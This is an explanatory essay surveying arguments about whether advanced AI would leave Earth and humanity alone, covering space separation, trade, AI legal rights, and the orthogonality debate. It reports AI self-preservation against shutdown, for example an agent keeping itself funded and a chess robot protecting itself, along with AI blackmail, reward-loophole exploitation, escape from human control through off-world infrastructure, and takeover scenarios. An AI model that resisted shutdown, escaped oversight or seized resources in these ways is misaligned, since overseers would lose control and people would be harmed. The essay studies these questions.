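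Solar panels do best in deserts such as the Sahara and the Atacama, where few people live. They do badly in rainforests, monsoon regions, cloudy coastal areas and high latitudes. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the land not under ice is poor for panels but decent for people. Because panels and chips need scarce minerals, AIs would put them where sunlight is strongest, first in deserts and then in orbit. By his figures, a panel in orbit receives about seven times as much sunlight as one at the best sites on Earth.

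Even in this hopeful account, people end up with less than they have now. The machines keep some sunny land and mine whatever ores people haven't already dug up. That leaves a smaller human population to recycle metal from the ruins of its cities and stay on Earth for good.

The comparison with trees is weak because trees can't grow beyond the treeline, whereas machines could put solar panels in Norway, as Bardi acknowledges. They would avoid doing so only because the same panels would produce more power elsewhere. The boundary of where machines build would therefore move if panels became cheaper, or once machines had filled the better sites.

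A standard equation for competition between species, which Gause used, shows how much separation people would need. If the number of machines stays fixed at M, the human population settles at

H = K − aM

Here *K* is the number of people Earth could support without machines, and *a* is the share of one person's resources that each machine uses. If, to use invented figures, *K* were 10 billion and *a* were 0.001, a trillion machines would reduce the population to 9 billion, and 10 trillion would reduce it to zero. Moving machines to space would protect people only if it reduced *a* to nearly zero, or if the machines' total use of Earth's resources stopped growing as their numbers grew. Bardi expects some mining on Earth to continue and doesn't say what would limit it.

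Bardi acknowledges the limits of his ecological argument. Gause's principle doesn't determine whether two species in separate habitats would talk to each other or forget each other. In a closing section that he calls highly speculative, he relies instead on mercy, which he thinks advanced AIs would have.

### The argument in steps

These writers differ about how machines would reach space, but one can reconstruct a common argument from what they say:

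1. Machines can work without air, water, food or a mild climate, so space suits them at least as well as Earth does.
2. Most of the energy and material they could use lies beyond Earth.
3. They could reach it and keep themselves going there without supplies from Earth.
4. They would go wherever they could get resources most cheaply.
5. Once there, they would not take or spoil what living things need on Earth.

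If all five are true, machines would live mostly in space and leave Earth to life.

The first premise depends on engineering, including how well computers in a vacuum can get rid of heat. The second is plainly true of energy but less clear for materials, because Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the whole asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. Most of Earth's material lies too deep to mine at present, and lifting anything off the planet takes a lot of energy, so asteroids could still be the better source for a long time. But machines seeking rock and metal on the largest scale would eventually find much of it on Earth.

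Nobody knows when the third premise might become true. Yamakawa (2024) estimated that AI systems might need more than a century to become fully self-sustaining at current levels of technology, although human help could shorten this considerably. Yamakawa got these estimates by asking language models how hard each necessary technology would be, so they are weak evidence about the date. A machine industry would need launch sites, mines and power stations on Earth before it could leave, and until then it would compete with living things for land and energy.

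The argument also assumes that life will stay on Earth. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) quotes a writer named Wordsworth, who hopes the entire biosphere will eventually extend beyond Earth, perhaps starting with enclosed habitats. If that happened, people and machines might compete for the same asteroids.

### Why distant resources might not protect Earth

If the first four premises are true, most machines would end up in space, but whether they would leave Earth alone depends entirely on the fifth.

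Better resources in space would affect the order in which machines used resources, but would keep them away from Earth permanently only if the drawbacks of using Earth always outweighed the benefits. A mining company that owns a rich mine in Chile doesn't close a smaller one in Ireland as long as the smaller one makes a profit. It may develop the Chilean mine first and, if it is short of workers or machinery, leave the Irish one for later. Machines that could build more machines would not stay short of equipment for long, so a shortage would only delay their use of Earth briefly.

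Moravec did not expect Earth to remain untouched. He told Platt (1995), in the *Wired* interview *Superhumanism*, that machines in space would soon turn all the local material into more machines and use all the available solar energy. They would form a sphere of intelligent matter "expanding outward toward Earth". With nobody holding back their development, they would overtake the machines on Earth and eventually be tempted to use the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. He expected the takeover to be quick and painless, and thought the machines would recreate people in simulations out of historical interest. Finney (1997), in the mailing-list post *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, also read Moravec as predicting only temporary stability.

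Continued growth would shorten that period. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that any steady growth in energy demand uses up Earth's supply surprisingly soon, and that further growth then has to draw on sunlight that misses Earth. They think AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3 percent a year to 15 percent. The world now uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 trillion watts, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 50,000 times as much power. Demand would match that sunlight in about 370 years at 3 percent growth, or about 77 years at 15 percent. At the faster rate, it would match the Sun's entire output roughly 150 years after that.

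No real industry has kept up 15 percent growth for nearly that long, and machines that moved into space early could spare Earth the first stage. But the calculation shows that a huge supply of energy can delay competition without ending it. Machines could also harm life from a distance, as in Soares's example of collectors around the Sun. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that even the small amount of sunlight that falls on Earth would be worth taking.

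Defending the fifth premise therefore requires a reason for machines to hold back that doesn't depend on how much they have elsewhere. Moravec suggested force in 1993. He wanted the companies on Earth to have built-in "police" clauses obliging them to act together against outlaws, and thought these might grow into a planetary defence. But by his later account, the machines in space would develop faster than those on Earth, so the defenders would fall behind. The mercy Bardi writes about would work if machines had it, but his ecological argument gives no reason to expect that they would. Machines might instead have the slight concern for living things that Christiano thinks could be enough.

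### Noah Smith's proposal to develop space

The economics writer Noah Smith suggests that people could help bring about this separation. In a December 2025 piece, which Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes at length, he asks why a superintelligent AI would leave people any of the world's water, energy, land or minerals. He suggests changing the AI's desires, and also changing its circumstances by speeding up the development of space, so that AI and humans compete less for scarce resources. Space is much less hostile to robots and computers than to people, and he points out that Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos are already trying to put data centres there.

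The proposal makes the most sense while machines are short of equipment and must choose between sites. If launches and orbital power were cheap, a company that needed another large data centre might build it in orbit instead of in a valley on Earth. This would help both wildlife and people, even if nobody had settled what AI systems want. Low costs would do less to restrain a superintelligence that could use both places at once.

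Developing space could also weaken people's control over machines. An AI system in a data centre on Earth depends on power lines, cooling water and spare parts that people can cut off. A system with its own power supply and factories in the asteroid belt would be much harder to stop, as with Moravec's orphaned research divisions. Developing space therefore gives machines less reason to take Earth's resources, but could also make it easier for them to do so.

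## The view that machines and living things would need each other

Some writers expect machines and living things to depend on each other, like the people in the payoff table who repair the machines that supply their power. Living things would then be safe because machines had a use for them. Living things might keep the planet cool, restore machines after a disaster, provide information, or work in exchange for goods. These reasons are all instrumental, so each would last only while machines had no substitute that took fewer resources.

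### Lovelock's cool planet

The British scientist James Lovelock was best known for Gaia theory, which holds that living things, air, oceans and rocks form a single system that keeps Earth fit for life. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicts that present AI systems will lead to electronic beings thousands and later millions of times more intelligent than people. He calls them cyborgs, meaning self-sufficient organisms made of engineered materials. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from the book, Lovelock (2020) writes that people need not fear the cyborgs because "initially at least" the cyborgs will need the whole organic world to keep Earth cool.

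The Sun gets brighter as it ages. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, a summary of the book, gives his figure of a 20 percent increase over the past 3.5 billion years, which he thinks would be enough to heat Earth's surface to 50 °C. Living things have countered much of this warming effect by removing carbon dioxide, which traps heat, from the air. Plants and algae use it to build their tissues, and some of that carbon ends up in mud on the seabed. Roots and soil microbes also speed up the breakdown of rock, which eventually turns carbon dioxide into limestone.

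Lovelock thinks that at 47 °C the planet would start heating irreversibly and end up like Venus. Many electronic parts can run at well over 47 °C, but today's computers would not survive on Venus, where the surface is about 460 °C. Machines that planned to stay on Earth would therefore share life's interest in a cool planet. Lovelock thinks life would need the machines too, because within several hundred million years the Sun will give off more heat than life can survive.

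All this happens so slowly that machines would have plenty of time to replace what life does. The Sun brightens by about 1 percent every 100 million years. Volcanoes add a few hundred million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air each year. The air holds about 3.3 trillion tonnes, so even if nothing removed any, the amount would take roughly 10,000 years to double. Burning all the world's vegetation would increase the amount much faster, by about half, but blocking about 2 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would roughly offset even a doubling.

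Lovelock concedes much of this. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he says the cyborgs could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight and might eventually move somewhere more comfortable, though he can't think of anywhere better in the solar system. The book considers whether they might replace plants with electronic light collectors, which would reduce the oxygen in the air. So his reassurance applies only while the cyborgs need a cool planet and can't yet cool it themselves, a period that might be short or never come. Even then, they would mainly need forests and algae. Lovelock says people contribute intelligence rather than cooling, but by his own account the cyborgs would be far more intelligent than people.

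### Life as a backup

Machines might also want living things as insurance. *Advanced AI, Space, Life, Logics, Ethics*, a post on an AI developers' forum, argues that an AI that wanted to last would keep Earth's life healthy because life could produce intelligence again after a disaster. Life has survived for billions of years, adapts without anyone directing it, and works on different principles from machines. A disaster that wrecked electronics everywhere, such as a software fault that spread between machines, might leave people unhurt and able to rebuild.

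One can work out roughly when this insurance would be worth buying. Let *c* be the share of its achievements that the AI gives up to keep living things, *p* the probability that a disaster disables every machine but spares life, and *q* the probability that the survivors then rebuild an AI with the same goal. Keeping them is worthwhile if

p × q > c

If *p* were 1 in 1,000 and *q* were 1 in 100, the AI should be willing to give up one part in 100,000. A very powerful AI might be able to spare Earth by giving up much less than that.

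The weak point is *q*, because a new civilisation would have goals of its own. An agent that wants the digits of pi gains nothing from the return of intelligence unless someone builds another pi-calculator. The forum post partly addresses this by arguing that people would want to repair or recreate the AI only if they were satisfied with it, which would give it a reason to treat them well. But the AI could also hide sealed copies of itself on the Moon and in the asteroid belt, with small factories and several kinds of hardware, and these would keep its goal exactly. Living things would then be useful to it only after a disaster that destroyed every copy but spared life on Earth.

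A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on any particular disaster. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addresses a hostile AI directly, in the hope that future systems will read the text. He points out that an AI can change its mind after sparing humanity but can't undo killing everyone. People might turn out to be useful in a way it hasn't foreseen, or it might be inside a simulation meant to test how it treats its creators. Turchin thinks each possibility may be unlikely, but he estimates the value of people's atoms to the AI at less than one part in ten billion, so even a tiny chance that people will matter could outweigh that value.

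Turchin's argument works only if the AI loses very little by waiting. As Soares pointed out, people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival. Turchin answers that the AI could make the risk from humans as low as it liked without killing them. That may be true of an AI that has already won, but a weaker one might not be able to wait safely. Turchin considers an AI that has only begun to improve itself the most dangerous kind, because it understands less and faces strong competition.

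An AI could also keep its options open without leaving Earth as it is, for example by storing frozen embryos and detailed records. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, an open letter, also asks a future AI to spare humanity. One reader discussing the letter worries that such arguments might persuade an AI to keep people alive in conditions that make life not worth living. A reply with the same title accepts that some of the letter's arguments are good reasons to keep some humans, but nowhere near as many as there are now.

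### Living things as a source of information

In 2023, Elon Musk announced plans for an AI devoted to understanding the universe and said it would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. The forum post makes a similar case for other species, describing biodiversity as a store of information that could help solve unforeseen problems. In the discussion of *Message to any future AI*, one reader urges an AI to get to know other minds because they might surprise it and make it reconsider how it understands the world.

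Living things hold information that would be hard to get any other way. An AI could easily store a person's genome, which fits into less than a gigabyte, but it couldn't work out from the genome what that person would say in a conversation. It also couldn't work out how a forest behaves from the genomes of all its species. An AI that wanted to know these things would have a reason to keep organisms alive, and perhaps to leave some of them undisturbed, since interfering with a forest changes how it behaves.

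But machines could be interested in living things without treating them well. Medical researchers are very interested in mice, which they cage, infect and dissect. In 1844, fishermen on an Icelandic island killed the last known breeding pair of great auks for a merchant who wanted specimens. Lovelock suggests that cyborg scientists may exhibit live humans, much as Londoners visit Kew Gardens to look at plants. He means this to be reassuring, but the humans might have no more choice about where they live than the plants do. Moravec expected machines to be interested enough in people to recreate them in simulations, but he still expected the machines to take over Earth.

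A curious AI might learn almost as much from a few thousand people as from eight billion, and it could use the resources it saved to study something else. So if Musk's argument is right, such an AI would have a reason not to destroy every human being, but a much weaker reason to leave people their cities, farms and freedom.

### Trade and the fate of horses

The argument from trade has more theory behind it, and it doesn't depend on people being better than machines at anything. In 1817, the economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently. The gain depends on how much of one good each must give up to make another. The party that gives up less has a comparative advantage in the good it makes. The table uses invented figures for an AI system and a person who can each make medicine or repair computers.

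| | Doses made per hour | Repairs done per hour | Doses given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the AI needs 40 repairs a day and people want medicine. Without trade, the AI spends 20 hours of computer time on repairs, and people working a total of 40 hours make 40 doses. If they agree on a price of five doses per repair, the people spend their 40 hours on repairs and receive 200 doses. The AI makes those doses in 10 hours, half the time it would have spent on the repairs. Any price between 1 and 10 doses per repair would leave both sides better off than not trading.

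However, the AI has other choices besides trading with people and ignoring them. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that Ricardo's theorem doesn't rule out that one party could do even better by killing the other and taking its property. Suppose the fields that feed these people could power another 15 hours of the AI's work each day. If the AI seized the fields, it would have to do the repairs itself, which takes 10 hours more than trading for them, but it would still come out 5 hours ahead.

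*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory of comparative advantage assumes each side owns itself and is free to refuse. A dictator who conquered another country would still want to give everyone the most efficient job, but the workers might not gain anything.

Even voluntary trade may not pay enough to live on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, uses horses as an example, as Soares did. Horses could still pull loads after engines arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate. Their owners also had to pay for stables and vets, and a tractor did the same job for less. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) quotes an account in which owners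 sold many draft horses for slaughter. A commenter on that post puts the American horse population at about 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million more recently.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, addresses this objection to his earlier claim that advanced AI would not make human labour worthless. The discussion of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* lists three differences between people and horses. People and AI systems are not perfect substitutes in the way that horses and engines were. People can use new technology to become more productive, which horses can't. People also own the AI systems, and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

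These are good reasons to expect people to keep finding work while they remain in charge. But the third reason assumes that people still own the machines, which is what is in doubt. The other two would matter less as machines learned to do everything people can do with the same tools.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), an AI researcher, thinks they misunderstand why. Ants could clean pipes, chase pests off crops, or mend cracks that people can't reach. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to make the work attractive. For that, the colony could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour.

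Grace argues that people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or promise to pay for it. Even a limited agreement would help both sides. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, they wouldn't have to kill them. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't prevent trade between them.

Grace's argument weakens the comparison with ants, but it doesn't show that trade would last. Ants can get into places people can't, whereas machines might eventually do everything people do. Grace accepts that humans would at some point become less useful to AI than ants could be to humans if ants could communicate. But she says this might happen well after AI had become very powerful, so people would still have some niche uses for a while.

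Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, is more optimistic about negotiation, partly because machines, unlike humans, don't have to eat other organisms to get energy. That doesn't rule out conflict, because green plants don't have to eat other organisms either, and the trees in Bardi's comparison still shade out the grass.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Trade also needs some assurance that the other side will keep its promises. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to provide this by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. The proposal is for systems at least as capable as humans, with goals that people would reject. It is meant to protect people and doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer, though Goldstein has also argued that language agents have a welfare.

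Under current law, the company that owns an AI system may switch it off or reprogram it at any time. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the system has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the payoffs below. The numbers are illustrative. The first in each pair is the payoff for humans, and the second is the payoff for the AI.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
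|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

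Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary bargains between people and AI systems, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, which a court can enforce one at a time. A court couldn't enforce a contract not to attack, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, there would be no court left. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have got from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have property rights so that they can keep what they earn, but think that rights to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their activities private, would probably make people less safe.

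They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But in these cases neither side could copy itself or replace the other with something cheaper.

The model favours trade in two ways. First, it leaves out discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains. With enough discounting, trade never adds up to the 5,000 from a successful attack, though Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were necessary. If each exchange is worth 3 and counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. For trade to be worth more than attacking, the discount would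 have to be below 0.06 percent per exchange. An AI might well discount more than that if it expected people to become less useful or to turn on it. Second, in the model the winner of a conflict gets a fixed 5,000, although an AI that seized the world's factories could go on using them.

Even in the version where trade gives the best results, both sides trading and both sides attacking are stable outcomes. An AI that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

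They accept that none of this works once people have nothing to offer, and that people's comparative advantage depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it may gain by hiring people for maintenance work, because people don't need chips to live. But if it is short of energy, people use up what it wants, and it would have a strong reason to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

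Salib and Goldstein think trade could last a very long time if chips remained the limit. But machines that could build their own chip factories would keep turning energy and metal into more chips until energy or metal became the limit.

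## The view that machines would have no goals opposed to ours

All the views so far are based on the assumption that machines will want something, and are about what this would mean for living things. Some people doubt the assumption, arguing that machines will have no wants of their own, that they will pick up human values from human writing, or that great intelligence will make them moral. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

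### Why machines might lack drives

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from the contrast between a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water, and a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it runs dry. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts from food and other supplies, and it dies if it stops. Natural selection removed the organisms that were bad at this, so the remaining ones tend to seek what sustains them and avoid what harms them. Heylighen thinks all values began this way.

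Organisms have evolved ways to detect what is bad for them before it kills them. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less food or more poison. Humans have inherited many such mechanisms, including pain, hunger and fear, and have added social norms and moral beliefs. These often conflict, as when someone on a diet sees a cake. Heylighen argues that nothing in the brain combines them into a single score.

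A language model has no such history. It doesn't make its own parts, and data centre staff keep its electricity on. If the power failed, the model would stop. It gets its goals from the people who use it, and developers and customers keep the systems they find useful and abandon the rest. Training selects in the same way, but faster, by strengthening the responses that people like. Heylighen expects this kind of selection to produce submissive systems. He worries more about flattery, and blames cases of psychosis and suicide on chatbots that encouraged people's delusions.

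Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has long held a similar view. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They thought people connect intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our ancestors, as social primates, gain rank.

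This is a good reason to doubt that machines would seek rank or territory for its own sake. But Omohundro's chess robot never had a drive to survive either, and it still protects itself because it can't play chess when it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says of a robot sent on an errand that "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead" (quoted in Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*). Someone else gave the robot its errand, but the errand still gives it a reason to keep working.

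Heylighen points out that a language model is active only while it processes an input. This describes a chatbot well, but developers also build agents that call a language model repeatedly and save their goals and plans between calls, so the goal persists even while the model is idle. Some of these agents now work for hours on a single task. Suppose a shop asks one to run its website for a year, and the agent finds that the account paying for its computing will be empty by June. It can't do the job after then unless someone adds money, so getting the money becomes part of the job.

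An agent that aims to keep the website running has a reason to stop the owner from switching it off, but an agent that aims to do whatever the owner currently wants does not, because if she wants it off, shutting down achieves its goal. Heylighen's picture of a system that exists to please its users fits the second agent. But training could produce either one, since both would please their users as long as nobody tried to switch them off during a task.

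Selection by users also does little for anyone who isn't a user. People bred guard dogs to be useful to their owners, and the dogs still bite strangers. If power companies choose the AI system that finds them the cheapest land, they may favour one that ignores the frogs living there. Hendrycks also reasons from selection but expects selfish machines, mainly because he thinks competition will lead firms to reward ruthless systems and check them less. Which of them is right depends on what customers reward and how closely they monitor the systems.

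Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. He advises against giving agents this power because it could lead to selection without human control, the danger that *Evolvable AI* describes. The self-copying factories that Schmidhuber expects in the asteroid belt would fall under this exception, as would Landry's self-maintaining machines. Heylighen's argument is therefore more reassuring about systems that people still power, repair and choose than about machines that could manage without people.

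### Values as a guide to what is relevant

Heylighen's second argument is that an intelligent system can't work without values, and that language models get theirs from people. It rests on the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what to take into account when almost anything might matter. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. This gives

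30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all, so an intelligent system has to ignore nearly everything. Heylighen argues that values make this possible by directing attention to what matters, as hunger directs an animal's attention to food.

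A language model avoids the search by predicting which words would plausibly come next, which it learned to do from texts whose authors mostly shared ordinary moral views. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it is likely to continue with "wrong" and extremely unlikely to continue with "a type of motor sport". Heylighen thinks this also applies to plans. A very intelligent language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible wouldn't suggest using human bodies as raw material, he argues, because nothing in its training would make this a plausible step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, since they learn knowledge and values together.

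He also doubts that anyone could build a dangerous machine by forcing it to pursue one goal. If a paperclip maker tried to eliminate every obstacle, it would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes, software bugs and so on without end. The remedies would also interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal would keep out termites, but the metal could rust.

Chess is an awkward example for this argument. A computer beat the world champion in 1997 after examining far fewer than 10⁸⁸ sequences. Chess programs concentrate on promising moves and judge the resulting positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. These judgements are values in Heylighen's broad sense of systematic preferences, but they all serve a single goal, and none involves concern for anyone. The frame problem therefore shows that an intelligent system needs some way of picking out what is relevant,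 but not that it needs human values, since a paperclip maker could learn what tends to matter for making paperclips without them.

An agent that can't predict what it will need may still have a reason to collect resources. Similarly, a shopkeeper who can't foresee everything that might go wrong keeps some savings, which will help with a leaking roof or a lost delivery.

The post discussed in *Orthogonality is expensive* raises a related objection to orthogonality. It argues that a system able to pursue any goal equally well would be extremely inefficient, because it couldn't save effort by specialising in recurring patterns. If so, most real systems will have skills and goals that are hard to separate, which makes it less likely that someone could take a system trained to help people and just give it a new goal. But the skills of a system that had spent years practising how to win contracts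 or battles would also be hard to separate from those aims.

### How much protection learned values would give

Human writing contains murderers' confessions and plans for wars as well as moral advice, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue all of these. Heylighen replies that public documents usually condemn such acts, which makes harmful continuations improbable in most contexts. But this fits badly with his own example of an AI helping a user who is about to lose his job, which might look for damaging information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. Blackmail is familiar in human life and fiction, unlike business plans for turning people into paperclips, so learning from text may protect people better against bizarre plans than against ordinary wrongdoing.

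Heylighen thinks developers can prevent obvious wrongs like blackmail by training models to refuse, and by asking experts to try to make them misbehave. He accepts that people can sometimes get around these protections.

Developers also train many models by scoring whether they complete a task, which can reinforce steps that no human author would have written. Heylighen recognises that systems trained this way can exploit loopholes in their scoring rules. The more a system learns from such scores, the less one can infer about its behaviour from the values in its initial training text.

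In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a different reason for optimism. A language agent keeps its goals in ordinary sentences that people can read, and it plans as if it had beliefs and desires. People can therefore predict its behaviour much as they predict one another's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their argument works whether or not the agent really has these mental states.

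According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's summary, language agents ease the problems that the cleaning robot illustrated: developers may reward the wrong thing, a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training, and nobody can read that goal from the system's numbers. The owner can write "clean the floor" and rely on the model to know roughly what people mean. She can also read the agent's plan before it starts.

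This helps only if the written goal and plan guide what the agent does, and a goal given in a prompt still depends on one learned in training. One reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini asks whether they paid enough attention to attacks on the underlying model, and how a world with safe language agents would become safe in the long run. Another critic, Yum, points out that malicious people could use well-behaved agents to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the original argument was about people losing control of AI.

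### Knowing human values and being moved by them

An agent can understand what others care about without sharing their goals, like a con artist who uses this knowledge to rob his victims. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a superintelligent machine that wants only to win at the board game Go. It might correctly work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would leave less pleasure in the world, but neither discovery would stop it, because it cares only about Go.

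Bostrom drew the same distinction in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its motives would be up to its designers.

Heylighen's account of language models gives a partial answer. Human values affect which words a model predicts, and therefore what it does, rather than being stored separately from the process that produces its output. The Go player's moral knowledge, by contrast, has no effect on its moves. But the same model can write the con artist's lines as well as the victim's, and its knowledge of human values helps with both, so something else has to determine which character it resembles when it acts. Developers try to settle this with further training, and researchers can test the result by giving a model a goal that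 conflicts with the values it states.

### Whether reason leads to morality

Some philosophers think that sufficient intelligence would bring with it a motive to act morally. According to Müller and Cannon, Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings understand better what is right and are also more strongly moved to do it. Hume denied this. If Kant was right, making machines more intelligent might also make them more moral.

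For this to happen, greater intelligence would have to bring greater rationality in Kant's sense. But a system could be extremely good at getting results without being rational in that sense. An article published by Oxford University Press (2015) gives the example of a "myopic machine" that is extremely efficient at changing its surroundings to satisfy its desires, and argues that Kant's view might not apply to such a machine even if it holds for beings with conscious goals and values. Kant's idea of rationality may also have morality built into it, in which case the claim that rational beings are moral would tell us little about beings that are merely clever.

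*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes a more everyday objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts the practical version of orthogonality has to stop regarding education as a means of moral improvement. This doesn't seem to follow. Education could make people kinder because most of them already have some sympathy, and learning shows them whom their actions hurt. Someone with no sympathy could learn the same facts and use them to swindle people more effectively.

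### Petersen's route from paperclips to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to show in more detail how a machine could reason its way to morality. He begins with how hard it is to specify a goal. Suppose a company tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The instruction leaves open whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long or if no paper is left for it to hold. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

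Hume's view makes it look impossible for a machine to learn what its goal should be. If the machine changes its goal because the goal fails to meet some deeper standard, that standard was already its real goal. If it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen suggests that the machine could instead adjust its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. He thinks people do something like this when they work out what they really want.

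A coherent agent also needs goals that stay consistent over time. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street based on Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom thinks someone with this quirk could still plan well, but Petersen argues that planning well requires an agent to cooperate with its future selves.

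Software can split and copy itself, so a machine may see no sharp line between its future self and a successor. Petersen expects it to design its successors to pursue its own goals, and to recognise that its designers built it to pursue theirs. A machine built to make paperclips would therefore ask why its designers wanted them, and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Because the designers' goals are connected with other people's, the machine would then look for a goal that fits as well as possible with everyone's, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

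Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 percent, because each step of his argument may be plausible while the whole chain is much less so. Five independent steps that are each 80 percent likely, for example, have about a 33 percent chance of all being true. He also excludes goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making clips of one alloy in one precise shape. If a superintelligence could have a goal like that, his argument would offer no protection. Coherence alone is not enough to make an agent ethical either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible.

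The step from successors back to designers seems especially doubtful. People know that evolution shaped them to leave descendants, but many use contraception without thinking they have misunderstood their own goals. Petersen could reply that his machine is still working out what it wants, and so needs evidence. But its designers' intentions would be evidence about its goal only if it already aimed to do what they intended, and the designers would have had to give it that aim.

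### Whether the argument for danger uses intelligence in two senses

Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for thinking AI could wipe out humanity depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. They think the first premise requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater and includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. They find the second plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set. If the two premises use different senses of the word, the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon don't try to prove that machines would be moral.

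Müller and Cannon point out that to become dangerous, a chess program would have to think about things beyond the board, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. People can also think beyond the game, and some then decide to let a child win, or to stop playing because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an AI able to work out that it could win at Go by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent would never consider whether some things matter more than winning.

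Häggström replies that the AI could consider the thought that something matters more than winning at Go, but might reject it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false things, and if "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", this thought is false. The agent needs a standard to judge a goal, and its standard is the goal it already has. It would therefore usually keep that goal, just as Omohundro's chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers.

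Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to smash a paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the paperclip maker changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. In return, the AI promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker would accept and rewrite its goal, because this would lead to more paperclips.

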